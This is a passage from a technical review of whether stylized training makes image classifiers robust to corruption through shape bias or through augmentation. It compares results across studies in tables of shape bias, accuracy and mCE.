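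The size of the effect fits the shape explanation less well. Switching from texture labels to shape labels raised shape bias by 8 points and accuracy on corrupted images by 5.8, or about 0.7 points of accuracy per point of shape bias. In the same tests, joint training on stylized images and photographs raised shape bias by 14 points. At that rate, accuracy should have risen by about 10 points, but it rose by only 5.8. Mixed labels produced slightly less shape bias than pure shape labels but no less robustness. The labels must have changed something that shape bias only partly reflects.

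Shape bias may have moved so little because Li and colleagues normalized ordinary photographs and conflict images with separate sets of statistics, and used only the photograph statistics when testing. A network trained this way can treat the two kinds of image somewhat differently, and its cue-conflict score reflects how it behaves when using the photograph statistics.

### Colour distortion, blur and noise

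If varied appearance is the common cause of both changes, ordinary augmentations unrelated to paintings or outlines should raise shape bias too. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that they do. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and altered a random half of the images in each batch. Gaussian noise raised shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns, which leaves their texture intact, had no effect (19.4%).

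The effects add up. In the next table, each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| and blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| and larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
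| and more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Colour distortion, blur and noise together gave a shape bias of 36.1%, almost the same as the 36.6% from joint training on stylized images and photographs. They make colour and fine texture less reliable without adding any information about shape, so the network relies more on the remaining cues. Mummadi and colleagues think stylization raises shape bias in the same way.

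The training objective seems to matter less than the augmentation. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 37.0% for SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by matching differently altered versions of the same picture. A network trained on labelled images with the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3% on clean images.

They also found that ordinary networks already contain a good deal of information about shape. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and fitted a linear classifier to the output of its last convolutional layers. The classifier identified the shape category of 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture category of 80.9%. A network that detects shape can therefore still have a low shape bias if it gives shape little weight. This agrees with the finding that retraining only the scales and shifts of a network's feature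 maps can make it far more robust.

The main results include no ImageNet-C scores for these networks, so they don't show whether shape bias affects robustness to corruptions. Such scores would be hard to interpret for the networks trained with noise and blur, since the benchmark contains both. Training on larger, central crops would allow a fairer test, because it raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% without altering colours or texture. Standard training uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the photograph's area, which often show an animal's fur but not its outline. If shape bias protects against corruption, the network trained only on central crops should be more robust than expected from its clean accuracy of 70.7%.

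Altering images does not always help, either. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* compares 39 augmentations. Randomly darkening images improved average accuracy on unfamiliar images the most, while a wavy elastic distortion lowered it by 3.5 points.

### Noise training and Mixup

Training on noisy images can raise shape bias a lot while barely improving accuracy on unusual images. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) found that three image generators used as classifiers had shape biases of 92% to 99%. Two were diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, and the researchers suspected that learning to remove noise encourages a model to rely on overall shape. A ResNet-50 trained on images with diffusion-style noise had a shape bias of 57%, compared with 21% for an ordinary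 one. Its average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images, most of them distorted photographs, rose only from 56% to 57%.

On ImageNet-C, Gavrikov and Keuper measured 44.4% accuracy for the noise-trained network and 41.1% for the ordinary one. That is a small gain for a network whose training included noise, but its score is limited by its clean accuracy of 67.2%, nearly 9 points below the ordinary network's. It kept 66% of its clean accuracy under corruption, while the ordinary network kept 54%.

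Mixup has the opposite profile. It blends two training photographs and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% boat is labeled 70% "dog" and 30% "boat". Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, compared mixup with ordinary training and with their own variant, also called Robustmix, which mixes coarse structure and fine detail in different proportions and makes the label depend mostly on the coarse structure. The scores are for ResNet-50, with the mCE figures taken after 600 passes over the data.

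| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 76.3% | 78.1 |
| Mixup | 23% | 78.2% | 67.5 |
| Robustmix | 37% | 77.1% | 61.2 |

Mixup improved mCE by 10.6 points while shape bias rose by less than 4. Better clean accuracy probably explains only two or three points of the mCE improvement. Joint training on stylized images and photographs improved mCE by 7.4 points and raised shape bias by about 14. Compared with Mixup, Robustmix raised shape bias by 14 points but improved mCE by only 6.3. If shape bias caused most of the improvement in mCE, the ratio between the two gains should not vary this much. Mixup doesn't vary style, though, so, like PixMix, it may work for a different reason than stylized training does.

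### Stylized networks among 48 ResNet-50s

Gavrikov and Keuper's tables let readers compare stylized training with other methods on the same architecture and the same tests.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| Stylized images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Stylized images and photographs | 35% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
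| Both, then tuned on photographs | 20% | 76.7% | 43.6% |
| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% | 50.8% |
| PRIME | 32% | 76.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |

AugMix and PRIME both made networks more robust than joint stylized training did, and those networks had slightly less shape bias. The network trained only on stylized images has by far the highest shape bias of the 48 networks, but it is less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network.

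Among the 33 networks left after excluding the 15 trained against adversarial attacks, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C is only about 0.09. (A rank correlation compares the order of the networks on the two scores.) But these 33 include two groups that behave differently. Ten networks trained with newer general recipes have shape biases of 13% to 21%, and most of them do well on ImageNet-C because they are better classifiers overall. Among the ordinary network and the 12 trained with special augmentations, the correlation is about 0.68. This figure is rough because several of those 12 are variants of one another, but it is too high to dismiss. Both explanations predict this correlation, so it doesn't favour either.

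In these tests too, the network tuned on photographs after joint training kept some of its robustness even though its shape bias was ordinary. It gained 2.4 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 5.8 for joint training alone. The 3.4-point difference could be due to the loss of shape bias or to the network no longer seeing varied styles, since 60 further passes over ordinary photographs would also weaken whatever else it had learned from the stylized images. The partial gain is therefore consistent with a mixture of the two explanations but doesn't establish it.

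## Which properties of stylized images produce the gain

The blends of photographs with stylized edge maps suggest that most of the robustness comes from varied appearance, but "varied appearance" is vague. Stylizing a photograph changes its colours, its fine detail and the statistics of its feature maps, and a network could benefit from any of these changes. Some of them may resemble the corruptions in the benchmark, in which case the scores overstate how well stylized training protects against other corruptions.

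### Styles from paintings and from photographs

Stylized-ImageNet takes its styles from paintings, which look unlike most ImageNet photographs. To test whether the styles need to be unfamiliar, Mummadi and colleagues instead stylized each photograph with another chosen at random from the same 20-class training set. The network trained on these images was nearly as robust as one trained on images stylized with paintings. They show this with accuracy curves for Gaussian noise and frost, not with an average, so we know the size of the gap only roughly.

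Styles taken from other photographs protect against noise almost as well as styles taken from paintings, even though photographs have only ordinary detail. This makes it less likely that networks learn to ignore noise because paintings contain unusually fine detail. The result doesn't help to decide between shape bias and data augmentation, since borrowing a style from another photograph also makes texture a poor guide to the class.

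The number of styles within an image may matter more for some tasks than for others. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports on networks that assign a class to every pixel. A convolutional network trained with one style per image was about as robust as one trained on ordinary images. Robustness improved as the researchers divided each image into more regions with separate styles, up to 16. One style per image is enough for a clear gain in ImageNet classification, so the benefit of using several may be specific to labelling pixels.

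### Resemblance to the test corruptions

Researchers who use ImageNet-C try not to train on its corruptions, but a training image can still resemble one. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an effect much like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that networks trained on such overlays made far fewer errors on motion-blurred images, while training with overlaid colour changes made no difference.

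To measure resemblance, they represent each way of altering an image, $t$, by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network $\hat f$, over a fixed sample of images $x$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The *minimal sample distance* is then the distance from the corruption to the closest of many alterations $a$ sampled from the training method:

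$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here $A$ is a set of 100,000 sampled alterations, and the second term averages over random versions $c$ of the corruption.

Suppose $f$ had only two numbers, the corruption lay at (3, 4), and a training method produced alterations at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−3, −3). Their distances from the corruption are 5, 1 and 9.2, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three alterations is (0, 0), which is 5 away, so a measure based on averages would miss the close match. Mintun and colleagues use the closest alteration because networks learn well from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

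They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness.

In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix alterations and trained networks on small subsets of them. About 1,000 random alterations worked as well as unrestricted AugMix, which normally produces around 5 million. About 100 of the alterations closest to the test corruptions did slightly better, while choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around 5 points. Variety seems to help largely because a varied set is more likely to include alterations that resemble the test corruptions.

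### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance matters this much, a method that does well on ImageNet-C may do worse on other kinds of corruption. To build a benchmark called ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors as on ImageNet-C and people can still recognize the objects. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50s, in percent, and how much each method lowers them.

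| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| Stylized images and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

Stylized training keeps a third of its improvement on the new benchmark, and AugMix keeps about 60%. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest of these methods, adds noise to square patches of the image and keeps an eighth. The greater difficulty of the new corruptions alone doesn't explain these losses, because error did not rise consistently in five other networks that don't get their robustness mainly from augmentation.

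The results for single corruptions are more informative. This table gives the change in error, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Corruption | Stylized images and photographs | AugMix | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | −13.9 | −25.4 | −8.3 |
| Single-frequency noise | −9.8 | −11.6 | −2.3 |
| Concentric sine waves | −5.1 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| Plasma noise | −1.9 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
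| Brown noise | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Inverse sparkles | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Perlin noise | +1.0 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Caustic refraction | +1.3 | −3.6 | −0.7 |
| Checkerboard | +3.4 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Sparkles | +4.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Stylized training lowers error on four of the ten corruptions and raises it on six, although the smallest increases could be due to chance. Most of its average improvement comes from the blue noise sample corruption, which scatters dark pixels over the image. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is much like the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and that their measure may not have captured the similarity. Over the other nine corruptions, stylized training lowers error by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 3.0 for AugMix.

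"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" does not calculate the minimal sample distance for stylized images, because it calls style transfer too complicated for that measure. It says the smaller benefit of stylized training on corruptions outside ImageNet-C may seem surprising, since stylized images don't look like any of the corruptions. The benefit is therefore less general than ImageNet-C results suggest, but nobody has shown that this is because stylized images resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions.

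The result is also some evidence against the shape explanation. If stylized training works because outlines survive damage that destroys texture, it should help with most corruptions that leave objects recognizable to people. Yet it doesn't help with brown or Perlin noise, which vary slowly and would seem to leave most outlines visible. Its failure to help with sparkles and checkerboards is weaker evidence, because those corruptions may break up outlines.

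### Fine and coarse detail

Mintun and colleagues suggest instead that stylization mainly changes texture and so helps mostly against high-frequency corruptions, which affect fine detail. Stylized training did well on the wave-like corruptions in the table, which are higher in frequency than brown or Perlin noise.

The idea builds on Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, who measured how much of each corruption is high-frequency. They subtract the clean image $X$ from the corrupted one $C(X)$, apply a filter $H$ that keeps only high frequencies, and calculate the share of the energy that remains:

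$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Noise has a high share compared with natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Blur also changes mainly the high frequencies, by removing them, while fog and contrast changes affect mainly the low ones. Training on images with Gaussian noise helps with the first group and hurts with the second, as the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C show, in percent:

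| Training | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 | 73 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 92 | 79 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| AutoAugment | 78 | 88 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

The network trained on noise apparently learned to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse structure, but fog and low contrast damage that structure. Training with AutoAugment, which uses more varied operations, avoided this trade-off, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes.

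But matching frequencies is not enough to make a network robust. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They think a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, because natural images carry less information there, but would lose too much information by ignoring low ones.

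Stylized training only partly fits this account. On ImageNet-C, joint training on stylized images and photographs helped most with noise, as expected, but it also lowered errors on fog and contrast, which training on noise raises. The network trained only on stylized images did poorly on blur, which doesn't fit either, since blur removes fine detail and should hardly affect a network that ignores it.

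A shape account would predict much the same pattern for noise, because fur is a fine texture and a dog's outline is large. Coarse structure isn't the same as shape, though. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images filtered so heavily that only blobs of colour remained, and the classifiers still reached over 30% accuracy. Broad stripes and patches of colour are also coarse, while a sharp outline contains high frequencies. The results of Kihara and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine noise without getting better at using outlines. Both explanations therefore predict better accuracy on high-frequency corruptions.

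### Retuning an ordinary network

Stylized training might teach a network new features or make it use existing ones differently. The retuning experiment of Mummadi and colleagues, which greatly improved an ordinary network's accuracy on blur, helps to separate these possibilities. It changed only the normalization layers, each of which standardizes a feature map $x$ and then applies two learned numbers to it:

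$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly the map affects the next layer. If $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0.1 for a map that detects fur, differences in fur have a tenth as much effect, but the map still detects the same pattern. The operation has the same form as AdaIN, with learned numbers in place of the painting's statistics.

Mummadi and colleagues retuned the network separately for each corruption, and did the same with the edge-map network. The table gives percent accuracy before and after retuning.

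| Original training | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Frost | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 61.3 → 82.7 | 43.0 → 77.3 | 66.6 → 81.0 | 78.5 → 87.0 |
| Edge maps | 67.8 → 80.2 | 44.5 → 71.7 | 61.0 → 73.7 | 70.9 → 74.8 |

Because each network was retuned on the corruption it was tested on, these gains don't measure robustness to unseen corruptions. But the network trained on photographs was more accurate after retuning than the more shape-biased edge-map network on all four corruptions, which suggests that the edge-map network's features were, if anything, less useful.

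Retuning on stylized images instead raised the number of shape answers on cue-conflict images from 63 to 130 out of 400. The comparable network trained on stylized images from the start gave 144, so changing only the scales and shifts produced about four fifths of the increase that full training did. This fits the view that ordinary networks detect shape but give it little weight. It also means that shape bias can rise a lot without the network learning much about shape.

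High accuracy after retuning doesn't prove that a network already had useful features, because retuning can build them from random ones. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the BatchNorm scales and shifts of networks whose other weights were random, and the deepest network, with 866 layers, reached 82% on CIFAR-10. But a 14-layer random network reached only 48%, so building features from random ones probably explains a small part of what retuning did for an 18-layer network.

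Retraining only a network's last layer is a stricter test, because it leaves the features unchanged. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports the results for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Last layer retrained on stylized images and photographs | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
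| Last layer retrained on stylized images only | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole network trained on stylized images and photographs | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Training the whole network raised shape bias by 13.3 points and accuracy on corrupted images by 5.9. Retraining only the last layer on the same mixture of images raised shape bias by 9.2 points. If shape bias caused the robustness, accuracy on corrupted images should have risen proportionally, by about 4.1 points, but it rose by 0.9. The two networks have almost the same accuracy on clean images, which makes this comparison better controlled than most in the dispute. Most of the robustness gain has to come from changes in earlier layers, even though the last layer can produce most of the rise in shape bias.

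Robustness may still depend on a classifier's ability to use shape, since retraining the last layer may change only its preference for shape.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (*Suppress and Diversify*, 2026) help to explain why earlier layers matter. They measured how much each feature of an ordinary ResNet-18 changes when the image is corrupted, and found that stable features become rarer in deeper layers, so there may be few left to reweight by the last layer. They also switched off half of the features in the first stage and fitted a new final classifier on clean images. Accuracy fell less under corruption when they kept the more stable half, and this held across 15 corruptions. This is better evidence that ordinary networks contain robust features than retuning is, because they used corrupted images to choose the features but not to train the classifier.

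### Shifted averages and spreads

Style transfer works by changing the averages ($\mu$) and spreads ($\sigma$) of feature maps, and corruptions change them too. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats corruption as a change of style. Standard batch normalization, as used in a ResNet-50, stores $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training and uses them at test time. If noise doubles the spread of a map, the stored $\sigma$ is half the actual value, and the later layers receive values in a range they did not train on.

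If stylized training helps by making networks tolerate such shifts, its advantage should shrink once every network uses corrected values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated both from unlabelled corrupted images for several ResNet-50s, without changing any weights, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They were not testing stylization in particular. The next table gives each network's mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, and its lead over the ordinary network.

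| Training | mCE, stored values | mCE, corrected values | Lead, stored | Lead, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 62.2 | | |
| Stylized images and photographs | 69.3 | 59.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 53.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 60.7 | 53.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 | 16.3 | 12.8 |

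Stylized training loses nearly two thirds of its lead, a larger share than any other method here, while AugMix loses almost nothing. In adversarial noise training, a second network learns to generate the noise that causes the most classification errors. Rusak and colleagues added stylization to this, training on 25% clean images, 30% stylized ones and 45% noisy ones. The combination was 2.7 points better than noise training alone with stored values, but no better with corrected ones.

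So much of the benefit of stylized training is probably tolerance to shifted averages and spreads, as we would expect from images made by changing those statistics. The shape explanation doesn't particularly explain why stylized training's lead shrinks more than AugMix's. But outdated stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can't account for the whole gain. The main networks of Mummadi and colleagues used group normalization, which calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from each image, and training on stylized photographs still raised their accuracy on corrupted images by 13.0 points. Group normalization normalizes several maps together, so it doesn't remove a shift in one map relative to the others. Stylized training may help with those shifts, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

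### Combining stylization with other augmentations

AugMix and training on stylized images have at least partly different effects. *AugMix* (2019) reports an mCE of 80.6 for ordinary training and 68.4 with AugMix. Adding stylized images lowered it to 64.9, but should have helped little if both methods protected the network in the same way. (The paper's text gives 64.1, but the 15 corruption errors average 64.9.) The results with corrected statistics also suggest that the effects differ.

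Siedel and colleagues tested combinations more thoroughly in their 2025 work on stylized synthetic images. They mixed real photographs with generated images, stylized some of each, and added TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple operation to each image. The best version reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Stylization alone doesn't explain that figure, because the training also included images with random rectangles blanked out and images with added noise, which is one of the corruptions in the test. Their ablations, which add one ingredient at a time, are more informative about stylization. The table gives accuracy on the corrupted versions of two harder datasets of small images.

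| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| Stylization | 62.3% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 39.4% |
| Stylization and TrivialAugment | 70.1% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic images | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Synthetic images and stylization | 63.7% | 39.2% |
| Synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 67.1% | 45.6% |
| All three | 71.6% | 48.0% |

Stylization adds 13.4 points on CIFAR-100-C when used alone, but only 4.2 on top of TrivialAugment. On TinyImageNet-C, it adds 10.2 and 5.0 points respectively. A network can apparently learn much of what stylization teaches from TrivialAugment's shifts, rotations and colour changes. The remaining gain could come from tolerance to changes in texture, since these operations mostly leave texture unchanged.

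Adding other methods to stylization does not always help. With all three ingredients in place, adding noise and blanked-out rectangles raised accuracy by another 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 on CIFAR-100-C, but lowered it by 0.8 on TinyImageNet-C. Adding Mixup together with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. A penalty for giving different predictions to different versions of the same image barely helped on CIFAR-10-C and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C. That penalty trains a network to ignore changes in appearance, so its failure may mean that the network had already learned to do so. The losses with Mixup and CutMix are harder to interpret. These methods probably interfere with stylization, since they should make no difference if they merely repeated its effect. Perhaps they make already distorted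 images too hard to learn from.

The experiments also roughly test the idea that altered images should stay close to natural ones. Siedel and colleagues measured closeness with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average features of two sets of images and how those features vary together. A higher FID means the sets are less similar. Stylizing half of the synthetic CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet robustness was highest at about that proportion. For a network trained only on synthetic TinyImageNet images, robustness was highest when all of them were stylized, at an FID of 39.1. These results suggest that FID doesn't measure the kind of closeness to natural images that matters for robustness, if any such kind exists.

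Siedel and colleagues favour a shape-based interpretation. Generated images have slightly unrealistic textures, and they think stylization hides these textures, so the network learns from the shapes, which are more accurate. But the ablations measure accuracy, not shape bias, and stylization improved robustness at least as much on real photographs as on synthetic images (by 13.4 points against 11.7 on CIFAR-100-C, and by 10.2 against 5.5 on TinyImageNet-C). Hiding unrealistic textures can't explain the gain on real photographs, whose textures are already realistic.

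## Whether the shape-bias score measures reliance on shape

Both sides depend on the cue-conflict score. Geirhos and colleagues treated its rise from 22% to 81% as evidence that stylized training makes networks use shape. Mummadi and colleagues used the same test to identify networks that were shape-biased but not robust. If the score measures something other than reliance on shape, both arguments are weaker, though not equally.

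### Familiarity with stylized images

Style transfer produces the cue-conflict images, so they resemble the training images of a network trained on stylized data. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, argue that this resemblance gives the network an advantage unrelated to shape. Geirhos and colleagues made their test images with a different algorithm from the one used for training, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

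Wen and colleagues built a test that doesn't use style transfer. For each of 2,400 photographs, they generated two versions that keep the local patterns but scramble the overall arrangement, so that an owl's eyes and feathers, for example, are scattered across the picture. The task is to pick out the original photograph from the three images. The network's answer is the image whose features differ most from those of the other two, and random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

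People chose correctly 85.5% of the time, an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%, and the network trained only on stylized images 52.6%, despite its much higher cue-conflict score. Maps of the pixels that most affect the output suggest that networks trained with stylized images often depend on one small part that survives repainting, such as the owl's eye.

This is a problem for the original argument, which says that outlines protect a network because they are much larger than the damage. Noise can obscure a small feature such as an eye about as easily as it obscures fur. A network that relies on such details could have a high shape bias without the protection that the shape explanation describes.

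The 52.6% may partly reflect a lack of recent training on photographs, since the test consists of photographs and pictures derived from them. A ResNet-50 that Wen and colleagues trained on photographs with some stylized images added scored 73.3%, slightly better than the ordinary network. They trained another network to put scrambled images in classes of their own. It scored 98.6% on their test, perhaps partly because it had trained on the same kind of scrambled image, but it classified only 24.9% of stylized photographs correctly, compared with 26.1% for the ordinary network. Noticing the overall arrangement and tolerating changes of texture therefore seem to be separate abilities. The experiment didn't include an ImageNet-C score for this network, which would have been a useful test of the shape explanation.

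*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* tests shape and texture on separate images, which offers another way to check what the score reflects. Its shape images come from spreading colour along edges but hardly across them, which flattens textures such as fur and brickwork while keeping outlines. Its texture images come from dividing a picture into 32 irregular cells and filling each with a random piece of the same picture. The table gives results for two ordinary networks and for the same two designs trained on stylized images.

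| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Accuracy, shape images | Accuracy, texture images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 18.1% | 32.6% | 84.8% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-101, stylized | 82.5% | 42.2% | 30.9% | 87.5% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 45.5% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 99.4% |
| Vision transformer, stylized | 93.8% | 68.3% | 30.5% | 91.6% |

(Clean accuracy is high because the test has only 16 broad categories.)

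The ResNet-101's shape bias more than quadrupled, but its accuracy on shape images rose by less than 10 points, while its accuracy on texture images fell by 54 points. The transformer's shape bias doubled with no gain in accuracy on shape images. Most of the rise in the score seems to come from worse texture recognition rather than better shape recognition. The ordinary networks were pretrained with different training recipes, so the stylized images may not account for the whole difference.

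### Preference and reliance

The central argument of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) is that the cue that determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict is not necessarily the one it depends on in ordinary pictures. For example, a network might classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because the skin texture covers the whole image, including the background, but still need shape to recognize a normal cat.

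Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture cue includes colour and pieces of contour. One test image, which combines a boat's shape with a chair's texture, still shows parts of the chair's outline. They think the comparison with people may be unfair too, because the human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have nudged them towards shape.

Their alternative is to suppress one kind of information at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They suppress global shape by shuffling a 3×3 grid of patches and local shape by shuffling a 6×6 grid. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths fur but mostly keeps strong outlines. They suppress colour by converting the image to greyscale. They test 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. For some of them,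 the table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the intact images.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
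| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.)

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed but only 28% when local shape was. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training makes them less dependent on it. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, suppressing local shape did more harm than suppressing texture in 88% of them.

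Part of the loss from shuffling comes from the false edges where patches meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew only the patch borders from a shuffled image over the intact photograph. With a 4×4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80.9% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 54.8% with full shuffling. The borders therefore account for roughly two fifths of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours.

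The conclusion also depends on what counts as shape. Mummadi and colleagues interpret high accuracy on shuffled images as reliance on texture, while Burgert and colleagues interpret the collapse in accuracy with smaller patches as reliance on local shape. The results are compatible. An eye or a paw, which can be described as either a local pattern or a local shape, fits inside a large patch and helps a network classify a shuffled image, but a finer grid cuts it up.

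If ordinary networks already rely on local shape, stylized training doesn't simply move them from texture to shape. But Burgert and colleagues didn't test networks trained on stylized images or use a corruption benchmark, so we can't tell from their results what stylized training changes instead.

### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Comparing 28% with 80% makes sense only if the two alterations are about equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of an image's fine detail, while 6×6 shuffling left less than a fifth of its edge structure. The network may have lost more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling did more damage to the images.

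Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the alterations on a common scale. They describe each image with statistics calculated by a fixed formula, not by a trained network, and find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged images. They then calculate $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, before and after an alteration. Their Semantic Degradation Index is

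$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an alteration lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.2, the index is 0.4. Alterations with the same index count as equally damaging.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly and so avoids the false edges that shuffling patches creates. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

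The switch to different alterations may explain the disagreement better than the calibration does. In a pilot test with one setting for each alteration and no matching, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64.1%) than under warping (72.3%). The same was true of three of the other four convolutional networks. Blur also damages outlines; at the pilot setting, it lowered one measure of edge preservation to 0.57, where 1 means no change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, dataset and image statistics they chose.

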